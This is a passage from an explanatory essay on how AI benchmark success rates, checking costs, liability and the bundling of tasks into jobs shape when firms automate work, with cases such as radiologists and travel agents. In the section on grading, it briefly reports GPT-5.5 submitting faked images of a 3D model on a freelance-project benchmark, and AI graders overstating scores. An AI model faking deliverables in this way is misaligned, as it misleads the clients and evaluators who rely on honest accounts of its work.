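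Newer models can explain part of the difference in speed, because progress may have accelerated since the survey's last models came out. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the survey's yearly gain also rose by a factor of 1.9, it would be about 0.8. Progress on the freelance projects would still be four times as fast, or nearly three times as fast if the factor were 2.8.

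Chained steps could explain some of the rest, since a small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly improve the chance of finishing the whole project. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, because success falls steeply as the work gets longer. The freelance projects fit it less well. 新智元 reports that the time a project takes a person predicts how hard it is for AI in programming, but not across the index as a whole. Either the longer projects don't have longer chains of essential steps, or something else determines whether they fail.

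That finding also complicates the contrast between tides and waves. If a freelance project's length hardly affects AI's chance of success, the curve of success against duration is nearly flat, so progress on these projects is a rising tide by Mertens and colleagues' definition. Yet if the log-odds of success rise by 3.2 a year, these projects would go from 10% to 90% success in about 16 months, compared with 10.7 years at the survey's pace.

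Better agents probably explain much of the speed. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to AI's inability to check its own work and fix mistakes, especially where checking means looking at a building or playing a game. In the July round, a second agent did this checking by acting as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it approved the result or the money ran out. This check should catch an empty file or an eight-second video immediately. It might let many unrelated projects pass within a few months, because they had all been failing for lack of the same ability.

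The July results don't isolate the effect of the checking, because the models changed at the same time and the budgets differed, with up to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If checking produced most of the gain, some of the past year's rapid progress came from a one-time improvement, and progress over the next year could be slower. But the rise from 16.1% to 41.3% came after the new method was in place, which is some evidence against a quick slowdown.

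The test set also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and it excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as with search-engine marketing. These exclusions probably make the success rates higher than they would be for freelance work in general. Their effect on the rate of progress is less clear, because nobody has measured whether AI is improving as quickly at dealing with clients.

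Developers' own reporting cannot account for the fast pace on the index, because the Center for AI Safety's July results, which human evaluators graded, already implied a gain of about 3 a year. Grading is the harder problem. When the center tried AI graders, they overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, and a grader could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

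Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grading is reliable. Nearly all the AI's work failed when the benchmark launched, and two people who each passed 3% of it at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex. About 40% of projects now pass, so evaluators have many more close calls to make, and the 11 minutes they spent on an average comparison in 2025 may no longer be enough.

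### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Grading 2026 models on MIT FutureTech's original tasks would show how much of the difference in speed comes from newer models. The survey's trend predicts a success rate of 81% on 90-minute tasks. If progress has run at 1.9 times that pace since the last models in the survey, the rate should be about 87%. If single answers have been improving as fast as freelance projects, it should be above 99%. A result near 81% would mean the survey's slow pace still holds for written answers and projects are improving faster.

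The same models could then do the same tasks as agents, with files, software and no word limit. Graders would judge a finished staff schedule or training program instead of a short description of one. If success fell sharply on the longest tasks, the survey's flat curve would be a poor guide to how well AI can produce the work people deliver.

For the freelance projects, the most useful experiment would be to rerun the 2025 models with the newer checking method and an equal budget. GPT-5 scored 1.7% working through typed commands and 0.8% operating a computer screen, so the setup can matter, though the difference was only two projects. If GPT-5 now passed on 10% of projects, better agent setups would explain more than half of the rise in log-odds since launch, but if it stayed near 2%, the newer models would explain most of it.

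OpenAI could measure how much agents have improved by testing each new generation on the same few hundred tasks that researchers delegated in March. Because the tasks would stay the same, the success rate wouldn't be affected by what researchers had learned about which tasks to delegate.

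## When a firm would hand a task to AI

A success rate measures how often AI's work is good enough. An employer also has to know what the work costs, including the cost of failed answers. The automation threshold is the success rate at which using AI for a task becomes cheaper than using a person, with all costs included.

The threshold is the success rate AI would have to reach on a particular task in a particular firm for automating it to save money. Because this rate can vary between firms, two firms can sensibly make different decisions based on the same benchmark score, which is the success rate AI has reached on some set of tasks. The threshold also differs from exposure, since a task can be exposed to AI even if no firm would save money by automating it. Actual adoption can come after AI reaches the threshold if managers haven't noticed the saving, or before if they have overestimated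 it.

### Checked and unchecked work

The same task has one threshold if a person checks the AI's work and another if nobody does. With checking, the firm pays for the AI and the check every time, and for a person to do the task whenever the AI fails. Checked use is cheaper than labor alone when:

success rate > (AI cost + checking cost) ÷ labor cost

Without checking, the firm saves all the labor but bears the cost of every error. Unchecked use is cheaper than labor when:

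failure rate < (labor cost − AI cost) ÷ cost of an undetected error

As an illustration, suppose a task takes a worker two hours at $40 an hour, the AI costs $1, and checking its answer takes half an hour, or $20. The worker's time costs $80, so using the AI and checking its answer saves money when its success rate is above 21 ÷ 80, or about 26%. If an undetected error costs $400, using the AI without checking saves money when its failure rate is below 79 ÷ 400, so its success rate must be above about 80%. If an error costs $4,000, the success rate must be above about 98%.

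However, a firm would be unwise to stop checking the AI's work at an 80% success rate. At that rate, unchecked AI costs about as much as the worker, while checked AI costs only $37 a task. Dropping the check saves $20 a task, but each failure then costs $400 instead of the $80 needed to redo the work. The firm therefore saves money only if the failure rate is below 20 ÷ 320, so the success rate has to be at least about 94%. If each error costs $4,000, it has to be at least about 99.5%.

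Steady progress in AI can end in a sudden drop in the human work a task requires. When a worker checks the AI's output, every ten-point rise in the success rate saves another 12 minutes of labor per task. At a 94% success rate, the worker still spends about 37 minutes on the average task, mostly on checking. If the firm then stops checking, it saves all of that time at once.

Mertens and colleagues found a 60% success rate across all their models, far above the 26% and far below the 94% in this example. A firm with these costs would use AI for a typical surveyed task and keep a person to check it.

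### What checking costs in practice

The half hour of checking is in line with measured times. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the average professional task took a person 404 minutes and cost $361. Experts spent an average of 109 minutes, or $86, assessing an AI's version. Dividing $86 by $361 gives a checked threshold of about 24%.

The team applied the rule that includes checking to OpenAI's models, counting a success when the AI's work beat the professional's. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised costs by about 11%. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, and using it would have cut costs by about 15%. Leaving out the cost of checks and corrections would have made GPT-5 seem 474 times cheaper than the professional.

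Beating a professional is a stricter standard than most firms need. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and most of the rest acceptable. If that sample is representative, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable, and a firm that accepted all of it would have saved nearly 60%.

Unchecked use is much riskier. The reviewers rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or about 1.8% of all its work. The category includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. Leaving out the professional saves about $360 a task, so if a catastrophic mistake costs more than about $20,000 on average, unchecked use loses money even if every other failure costs nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of their estimates.

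They also calculated the savings if the AI tries again after each failure and every attempt is checked. This raises GPT-5's estimated saving from 15% to 39% without changing the break-even success rate. But the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model fails a task every time, as often happened in METR's data, retrying mostly adds the cost of another check.

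### What the rules leave out

The checked rule assumes that the person catches every error. If the check in the $80 example misses one error in ten, the threshold rises from 26% to 47% when a missed error costs $400, and to about 88% when it costs $4,000. Having a person check the work therefore does little to lower the threshold when errors are expensive and hard to spot.

Other omissions understate AI's value. A failed answer may still be a useful draft. If every failed answer cut the remaining work by a quarter, checked use would save money at almost any success rate. The rules also assume the worker never makes mistakes. If the worker made a $400 error one time in twenty, the threshold for unchecked use would fall from 80% to 75%.

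Neither rule includes setup costs. At a 60% success rate, checked use saves $27 a task in the example. If the firm spends $10,000 on setup, it has to do the task about 370 times to recover the money. That might take a large insurer a morning and a small office years.

### Fixed costs and the computer-vision study

The best-known estimate of how much such costs matter comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied computer vision, an earlier kind of AI that recognizes things in images. The researchers identified 414 tasks in US non-farm businesses that computer vision might do, including inspecting products and reading medical scans. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about the accuracy required, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same work. Automation made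 financial sense for work that accounted for only 23% of the pay for these tasks.

(The study's director, Thompson, and Saccocio describe it as covering about 1,000 tasks. The paper itself lists 420, including six outside the businesses it analyzed.)

The team illustrates the problem with a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of their work, so a camera system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. But the team estimates that a custom system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. If the system lasted five years, as the team assumes, a firm would need more than 200 bakers to cover these costs alone.

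Svanberg and colleagues call the size at which a system breaks even its "minimum viable scale." Few firms reach it, and even one with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. When they assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share of pay worth automating rose only from 23% to 49%. It reached 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy.

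These results are based on 2022 and 2023 prices, and language models have since removed much of this barrier. One general-purpose model can draft a staff schedule, a complaint reply and a supplier contract, and developers charge for each use, so the bakery can try it for a few dollars. Svanberg and colleagues expected some of this, noting that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones and that firms already hold plenty of text. They also expected many firms would still have to adapt the models to their own products.

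The 2024 study considered only systems accurate enough to replace the worker on a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let the firm choose how accurate a vision system to build, with people doing whatever the system can't. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest choice is often a fairly accurate system working with a person. In this model, about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating at the level of single firms, mostly through partial automation. The two studies use different cost models, so the drop from the 2024 study's 23% does not mean automation has become less attractive.

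Li and colleagues expect the same logic to hold for language models. This is only partly convincing, because the firm in their model pays for the extra accuracy itself, whereas a language model's developer pays for most of the improvement and spreads the cost over millions of users. If the success rate on a firm's task rose from 60% to 70% between two language models, the firm may have paid nothing for the gain. The logic applies better to the last few percentage points of reliability, which often depend on the firm's own data and procedures.

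### The last mile

In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* (2024), Fleming, Thompson and Li use "last mile" for the work of fitting a general model to a particular workplace. To have AI answer customers' complaints, for example, a firm has to connect it to the order records, decide what it may read, supply the refund policy and arrange for a person to take over difficult cases. Thompson told a conference in April 2026 that the last mile is "a big deal," according to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*

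Some of the knowledge a task requires may exist only inside the firm. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted AI to identify its own parts from customers' photos of broken ones. A general model is unlikely to have been trained on enough images of those parts to tell them apart.

MIT FutureTech's survey excludes these costs. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the costs could be substantial and could limit adoption, especially by smaller firms. To test how AI performs without all the information a task requires, Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts. A firm has to pay someone to supply such details or accept a lower success rate.

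A firm also has to measure how often AI succeeds at the firm's own task. To be 95% confident that AI fails less than 2% of the time, it would have to check about 150 answers and find no failures. At $20 a check, that costs $3,000 for one kind of task, and a new model may require a new test. A published average over thousands of tasks can't replace this test, because the firm's task may be one that AI does unusually badly.

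Vendors can spread last-mile costs by selling one adapted system to many firms. Fleming, Thompson and Li estimate that this would make nearly four times as much vision work worth automating. But the estimate leaves out vendors' sales and administrative costs, and Svanberg and colleagues doubt that any vendor could sign up more than a fraction of a market. Firms can also spread the costs over more of their own work. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that firms will invest more readily when they can automate a whole job. Whether they can depends on how the job's tasks fit together.

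### Liability and regulation

Legal liability is part of the cost of an undetected error. If a mistake in the $80 task could lead to a $40,000 settlement, the AI would need a success rate of 99.8% for the firm to use it unchecked. But a law that requires a licensed person to approve the work rules out unchecked use however reliable the AI becomes, so the firm keeps paying for the check.

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) tried to include such limits in a forecast for 923 occupations. They had four open language models rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. They capped their automation index, which runs from 0 to 1, at 0.3 for activities where a failure could bring serious litigation, and set it to 0 where a failure could injure or kill someone.

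These caps are assumptions, and they probably overstate how permanent the barrier is. A cap on a risky activity stays in place however much AI improves, whereas under the cost rule a firm would accept the risk once failures became rare enough. A review of a sample of the ratings by 31 experts provides more useful evidence. On the activities the models disagreed on most, experts in management, law and related fields gave an average risk of 2.86 out of 5, compared with the models' 2.51. The sample had only 34 such activities, but the gap suggests that people held responsible for mistakes may be more cautious than automated ratings would indicate.

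### Whether cost decides

Thompson and Saccocio argue that firms will hand a task to AI when it costs less than a person, and that an impressive demonstration won't be enough. They want managers to judge AI by its full cost per task, including the cost of reviewing and correcting its work. They think getting from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step, so they expect AI to assist with most tasks without replacing the worker.

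Current prices support the emphasis on full cost because the AI itself is often the smallest part of it. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested agents on questions about an archive of scanned financial records. An average attempt cost $0.62 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.56 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.45 with Gemini 4 Argon, so the example's $1 is realistic for a modest agent task. The table shows how the example's thresholds change when one cost changes.

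| | Checked use pays above | Unchecked use pays above, $400 error | Unchecked use pays above, $4,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 26% | 80% | 98% |
| AI costs $0.10 | 25% | 80% | 98% |
| AI costs $10 | 38% | 83% | 98% |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | 14% | 80% | 98% |
| Labor costs $20 an hour | 28% | 90% | 99% |

Making the AI ten times cheaper hardly matters, but halving the checking time nearly halves the checked threshold. This favors work that a computer can check, such as code with good automatic tests. Low wages barely affect the checked threshold, because they reduce the cost of checking as well as the savings on labor. They raise the unchecked threshold, because the firm saves less on labor while an error costs as much as before.

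A firm can't work out its AI costs from list prices alone. Sol and Argon have the same list prices for new input, stored input and output, but Argon cost four times as much per attempt, mainly because it processed far more text at the full input price. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents doing coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Even on the same problem, the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

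Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. A firm can therefore get the performance of last year's best model for much less, but may pay more each year if it needs the newest one.

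Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasts based on METR's time horizons leave out the cost of running the AI. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so the rising cost of AI is a problem only if it rises faster than the cost of labor. On the GDPval tasks, GPT-5 cost about 0.2% as much as the professional, so its cost could rise much more than the professional's before it became the more expensive option.

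Running AI on a whole project can cost much of what a firm would pay a person to do it. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent that used Claude Fable 5's full $150 budget on a typical $200 project would have to succeed 75% of the time to break even, not counting the cost of checking its work. Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects. For work like this, the price of running AI can determine whether a firm automates, and a cheaper agent could make automation worthwhile even if it succeeded no more often.

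## How automated tasks add up to an automated occupation

A firm can compare costs one task at a time, but it hires a person to do many tasks together. An occupation crosses the automation threshold when a firm would pay less to get all of the work done without the person. Long before then, AI may do enough of the tasks for the firm to need fewer people. The way a forecast adds up the tasks partly determines which of these events it predicts.

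### Three rules

The simplest rule is to average over an occupation's tasks, as exposure indices do. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* cites the best-known estimate, that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half for about 19%. An average works well when tasks are separate. If a translator gets 50 unrelated letters and AI handles 40 of them well, the translator has 10 left to do.

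In other jobs, the task AI does worst determines whether it can replace the worker. AI may write a hotel's schedules and supplier contracts perfectly, but the hotel still needs a manager if AI can't deal with a flooded ballroom an hour before a wedding. The economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy. In a summary of their work, Balsinde (2026) reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%, because the remaining tasks would still limit output.

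The product rule applies when every step in a sequence has to succeed and nobody fixes mistakes. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds is the product of their success rates. The table compares the three rules for a job with ten equally important tasks.

| | All at 70% | All at 90% | All at 95% | All at 99% | Nine at 99%, one at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 91% |
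| Weakest task | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 20% |
| Product | 3% | 35% | 60% | 90% | 18% |

The average shows how much of the work AI could do, the weakest task shows whether the job still needs a person, and the product shows how often AI would get the whole job right if nobody checked its work. In the last column, AI does 91% of the work well on average, but a firm that dismissed the worker would get a good result less than one time in five.

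Under the product rule, most of the gain comes late. In a chain of ten tasks, raising each task's success rate from 70% to 90% adds 32 percentage points to the chain's success rate, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 56. But multiplication alone doesn't make the chain's improvement sudden. At the survey's pace, a single task takes 10.7 years to go from 10% to 90% success. A chain of ten such tasks reaches 10% only when each task is at 79%, and then takes about 7.8 years to reach 90%.

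### When errors coincide or someone repairs them

Ten steps that each succeed 70% of the time give a 3% chance of completing the whole job only if the errors are independent. In practice, errors often share a cause. If AI doesn't know that two housekeepers are sick, the hotel's schedule, overtime budget and message to staff will all be wrong. If all ten steps failed in exactly the same 30% of cases, the whole job would succeed 70% of the time, the same rate the weakest-task rule gives.

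Most jobs probably lie between these extremes. Suppose missing information ruins every step in 20% of cases, and each step independently succeeds 87.5% of the time in the rest. Each step still succeeds 70% of the time overall, but the whole job now succeeds 21% of the time. MIT FutureTech's survey can't show how much errors overlap within a job, because it tested each task separately and never had AI work from its own earlier output.

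Correcting errors matters as much as correlation. If someone catches and fixes half of AI's errors at each step, a step that AI gets right 90% of the time comes out right 95% of the time, and the chance that all ten steps come out right rises from 35% to 60%. If the person fixes nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 90%. A good checker can make up for a large gap in AI's reliability, but ten separate checks may use up most of the time that AI saves.

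### Chains with a single check

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model where a firm should place these checks. Their example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist could ask AI only for the draft and check it. Or AI could do the three middle steps as an "AI chain", with the data scientist checking only the finished report and still doing the first and last steps.

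A chain needs only one check, but AI has to get every step in it right. The model assumes that after a failure AI repeats the whole chain, and the person checks again, until it succeeds. This gives:

expected human time = time for one check ÷ product of the steps' success rates

Suppose AI succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time and a check takes a person 10 minutes. Checking only the final result takes about 14 minutes of human time on average, including repeat checks after failures, while checking each step separately takes about 33 minutes. The single check is quicker whenever each step's success rate is above about 58%.

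Because one check can cover several steps, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds only 30% of the time at the middle of three steps, which a person could do in 6 units of time. The step before it takes 25 units, whether a person does it or checks AI's version. Giving AI all three steps takes 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 if the firm chooses whichever of AI or a person takes less human time at each step separately. Nearly all the saving comes from no longer doing or checking the first step.

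The order of the steps also affects whether a firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and human time falls from 28 units to about 24. An exposure index would give both orderings the same score.

In the model, deployment can also change abruptly while AI improves smoothly. For example, a workflow might have an easy step that takes a person 8 minutes and a hard step that takes 6. As AI improves, the firm goes from using it for neither step, to using it for the easy one, to using it for both with a single check. When the firm makes that last switch, AI gets the hard step right only about 42% of the time. A person who specialized in the hard step would lose that work all at once, after a tiny improvement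 in AI.

In the model, the switch suddenly changes who does what, but total human time doesn't jump, because the firm switches at the point where both arrangements take equally long. After the switch, human time falls faster. On the model's scale of AI quality, which runs from 0 to 1, human time falls from 14 minutes at 0.50 to 10.3 at 0.92, and then to 5.1 at 0.98.

To look for chains in practice, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's tasks with records of what people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the team had a language model order them. The tasks people used AI for came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when the tasks were randomly shuffled. Among similar tasks or occupations, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task right before or after it did. That is a sizable difference, since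 only 13% of O\*NET tasks in the data involved AI.

The team also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. In that catalogue, AI use was lower when the exposed steps were scattered, even with the same share of exposed steps. In the O\*NET data, the equivalent effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues present all these results as associations. People may keep using a chatbot for the next task because it is already open, which would produce similar runs of AI use even if it never reduced the checking people had to do.

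### What workers do with the time they save

A chain reduces the time a person spends on some steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what happens when the person spends that time on the rest of the job. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used the term in 1993 for production in which one bad part can ruin the whole.

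In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the value of a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and in the simplest version the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. If the firm rents a tool that does one task at a fixed quality, the worker can spend more time on each remaining task and do it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

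For a job with *n* tasks, automating *k* of them raises output when:

tool's quality ÷ worker's original quality > ((*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*)^((*n* − *k*) ÷ *k*)

If a job has five tasks and the firm automates one, the right-hand side is 0.8 to the power of 4, or 0.41. A tool 41% as good as the worker at that task would still raise output, because the worker would have 25% more time for each of the other four.

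If the tools are exactly as good as the worker was, automating one task multiplies output by 2.4, two by 4.6, and three by 6.25. With four automated, the worker spends all week on the last task and does it five times as well as before. Automating that task too, with a tool only as good as the worker originally was, would cut output by four-fifths. Automation can therefore make the remaining bottleneck task more valuable and raise the pay of the person who does it.

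Adoption can still come in jumps. Suppose the five-task worker's original output is worth $1,000 and each tool costs $1,000. When tools are 81% as good as the worker, one tool adds $978 of output, which is less than it costs, but two together add $2,038, slightly more than their $2,000 cost. The firm therefore automates nothing until tools are about 80% as good as the worker, and then automates two tasks at once.

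These gains are so large because the model assumes that twice the time produces twice the quality. A hotel manager who spends a week on a guest's complaint won't resolve it five times as well as one who spends a day. If extra time improves the remaining tasks only a little, pay rises less and the last task gives the worker less protection.

Workers may also need to keep doing some tasks that AI could take over. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, argues that doing one task often makes people better at related ones. When AI can do only the first few tasks in such a group, output then changes little, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. Output changes more once AI can do the rest.

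Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%. Gans points out that lawyers in this position might give clients better service and attract more work, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper or better. Gans also warns that pay becomes harder to predict once a firm can credibly threaten to automate the whole job.

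### Jobs that are cheap or costly to split

The discussion so far has assumed that a firm can give any task to AI without disturbing the others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models what happens when separating tasks is costly. In its two-task model, if splitting the tasks is cheap (a "weak bundle"), AI takes over one and the person's job narrows to the other. If splitting them costs too much (a "strong bundle"), the person keeps both tasks and AI helps them do the work better.

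Travel agents' tasks formed a largely weak bundle. The person who suggested a destination didn't also have to book the flight, and websites took over most bookings. Garicano reports in *The task is not the job* that the number of US travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. Those who stayed moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

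Garicano gives three reasons why a job's tasks can be hard to separate. The first is unpredictable demand, as when a routine customer call turns into a delicate complaint. A Chinese customer-service firm kept human agents partly because switching between AI and people mid-call would have been too costly. The second is that doing one task helps a worker do the next one better. The third is shared responsibility for the result. If AI drafts an audit and a person signs it, the client still wants someone to hold accountable.

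One job can survive while a neighboring job shrinks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% through 2034, but employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. A forecast for accounting as a whole would miss this difference. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, presents a model in which automating a task can eliminate the less expert role that used to do it while the expert's job survives.

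A strong bundle may not last. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a July talk, Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, for example because AI gets better at passing on all the background when it hands a case to a person, a firm could split a job it once had to keep whole. This could happen even if AI got no better at the tasks themselves.

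### Radiologists and Hinton's prediction

Radiology is the usual test of these ideas. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five to ten years (Smith, *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, 2025). AI soon became good at some of their tasks. CheXNet, a free model from 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*).

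Yet in 2025, US residency programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, according to Mousa's article, excerpted in A Learning Day's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, gives an average of $571,000.

Garicano's explanation is that radiologists have a strong bundle. Besides reading scans, they talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases, and a radiologist who knows the patient's history reads the scan better. Reliability also matters. Knowable Magazine cites the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who says that even an AI that is better on average will make some mistakes people would not, so radiologists have to evaluate its decisions.

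*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* offers a rival explanation based on the law. It argues that radiologists keep their work largely because patients can't legally replace them, medical billing pays for human labor, and a hospital that relied on AI alone would risk a malpractice suit. Its author checked ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. The essay also notes that limits on training restrict the number of radiologists, so lower demand might reduce their pay before it reduced their number. But their pay is high too, which is evidence against a hidden fall in demand.

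People in the field disagree about how much of a radiologist's job AI could already do. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes a claim by Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI. If he is right, a list of tasks may leave out something important about the job.

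Hinton's prediction about employment was wrong, which shows that AI's success at one task is an unreliable sign that a whole job will disappear. The failure is weaker evidence that other jobs are safe. If radiologists have kept their jobs because they also see patients and handle hard cases, many professions should have similar protection, but if they have kept them because of the law, most office workers have much less. Hospitals could help settle this by trying AI alone on routine scans where regulators allow it. If they still chose to have radiologists read those scans, the bundle of tasks would be the better explanation.

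### Whether AI takes the expert or the simple tasks

Even when a job survives, automation can change who qualifies for it. In a 2025 paper that Gans summarizes, David Autor and MIT FutureTech's Neil Thompson ask whether automation removes a job's expert tasks or its simpler ones. Expert tasks involve using specialized knowledge to solve problems and make decisions.

If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions, problems and clients. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so pay may rise while employment falls. If technology instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do what remains, and employment may rise while pay falls. A forecast that tracks only the number of jobs would miss experienced workers' loss of pay in the second case.

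The survey offers only indirect evidence about which of these to expect from AI. AI's success rate falls only a little as tasks get longer, and if longer tasks tend to need more expertise, AI is improving at expert and simple work at about the same rate. In that case, AI would not reliably raise or lower the skill a job requires. But length is a poor measure of expertise. Typing up notes from a long meeting can take all afternoon, while an experienced lawyer may spot a fatal clause in five minutes. Asking the survey's graders how much training each task requires would give a better answer.

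### Exposure spread over many tasks or few

The focus mechanism predicts that workers do better when AI takes over only a few of their tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this with résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified what each firm used AI for and compared those uses with the O\*NET tasks of the firm's occupations. They then calculated each occupation's average exposure and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. A program that files expense reports, a small part of many jobs, produces more concentrated exposure than a customer-service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's tasks.

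Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. To reduce this problem, the team relied on differences in where firms usually recruit. AI was cheaper to adopt for firms that usually recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates. They found that raising an occupation's average exposure by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated the exposure was raised that share by about 7.5%, offsetting about half of the loss.

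Within firms, employment in highly exposed jobs near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed jobs. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and once that growth is counted, these high-paid jobs slightly increased their share of total employment.

The rising tide finding suggests that future workers may get less of this offset, though neither paper tests this inference. If AI becomes good enough at all of a job's text tasks at about the same time, average exposure rises but concentration doesn't, and the worker has fewer tasks to move to. Simply adding the two estimates implies that the occupation's share would fall by about 7% if average exposure and concentration both rose by one standard deviation, and by about 22% if average exposure rose but concentration fell by the same amount.

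These numbers date from before most firms used language models, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The premise may also be too strong, because similar progress across task lengths and most job families doesn't show that the tasks within one job improve together. OpenAI's agents, for example, did far better at some of the company's technical work than at the rest. Costs also differ between tasks, so a firm might automate one task years before another on which AI has the same success rate.

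### Physical and personal tasks

People could shift their effort to physical and personal tasks, which the survey mostly left out. A nurse who spends less time on records, for example, can spend more with patients. Garicano expects most careers to survive this way, with AI doing more of the thinking while people keep the physical and social parts, but acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will last.

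Occupations differ in how much of their work is text. A hotel manager walks the building, calms guests and settles arguments among staff, but a copywriter or claims processor may work almost entirely with text. For those workers, the survey covers nearly the whole job, so the inference about a rising tide is strongest.

Physical work also protects a job less when the job consists of only a few tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* makes this point about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive while others load the trucks and plan the routes. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. A survey of text-based tasks doesn't cover driving, but reliable self-driving trucks could remove most of the job at once. Trucking companies have a strong reason to pay for them because doing so would save the driver's entire wage.

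When physical and personal tasks remain, employers will keep the same number of workers only if more time on those tasks is worth paying for. Suppose text work takes up half of a hotel manager's week and AI takes over all of it. The hotel could have its managers spend twice as long with guests and staff, or employ half as many managers. It will keep them all only if the extra attention brings in enough business to pay for the hours AI has freed.

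## Turning success rates into dates

People who ask when AI will automate a job usually want a year. To give one, a forecaster needs to know how often AI succeeds now, how often it would have to succeed before a firm handed over the work, and how fast success is rising. On the log-odds scale, the wait is then a simple division:

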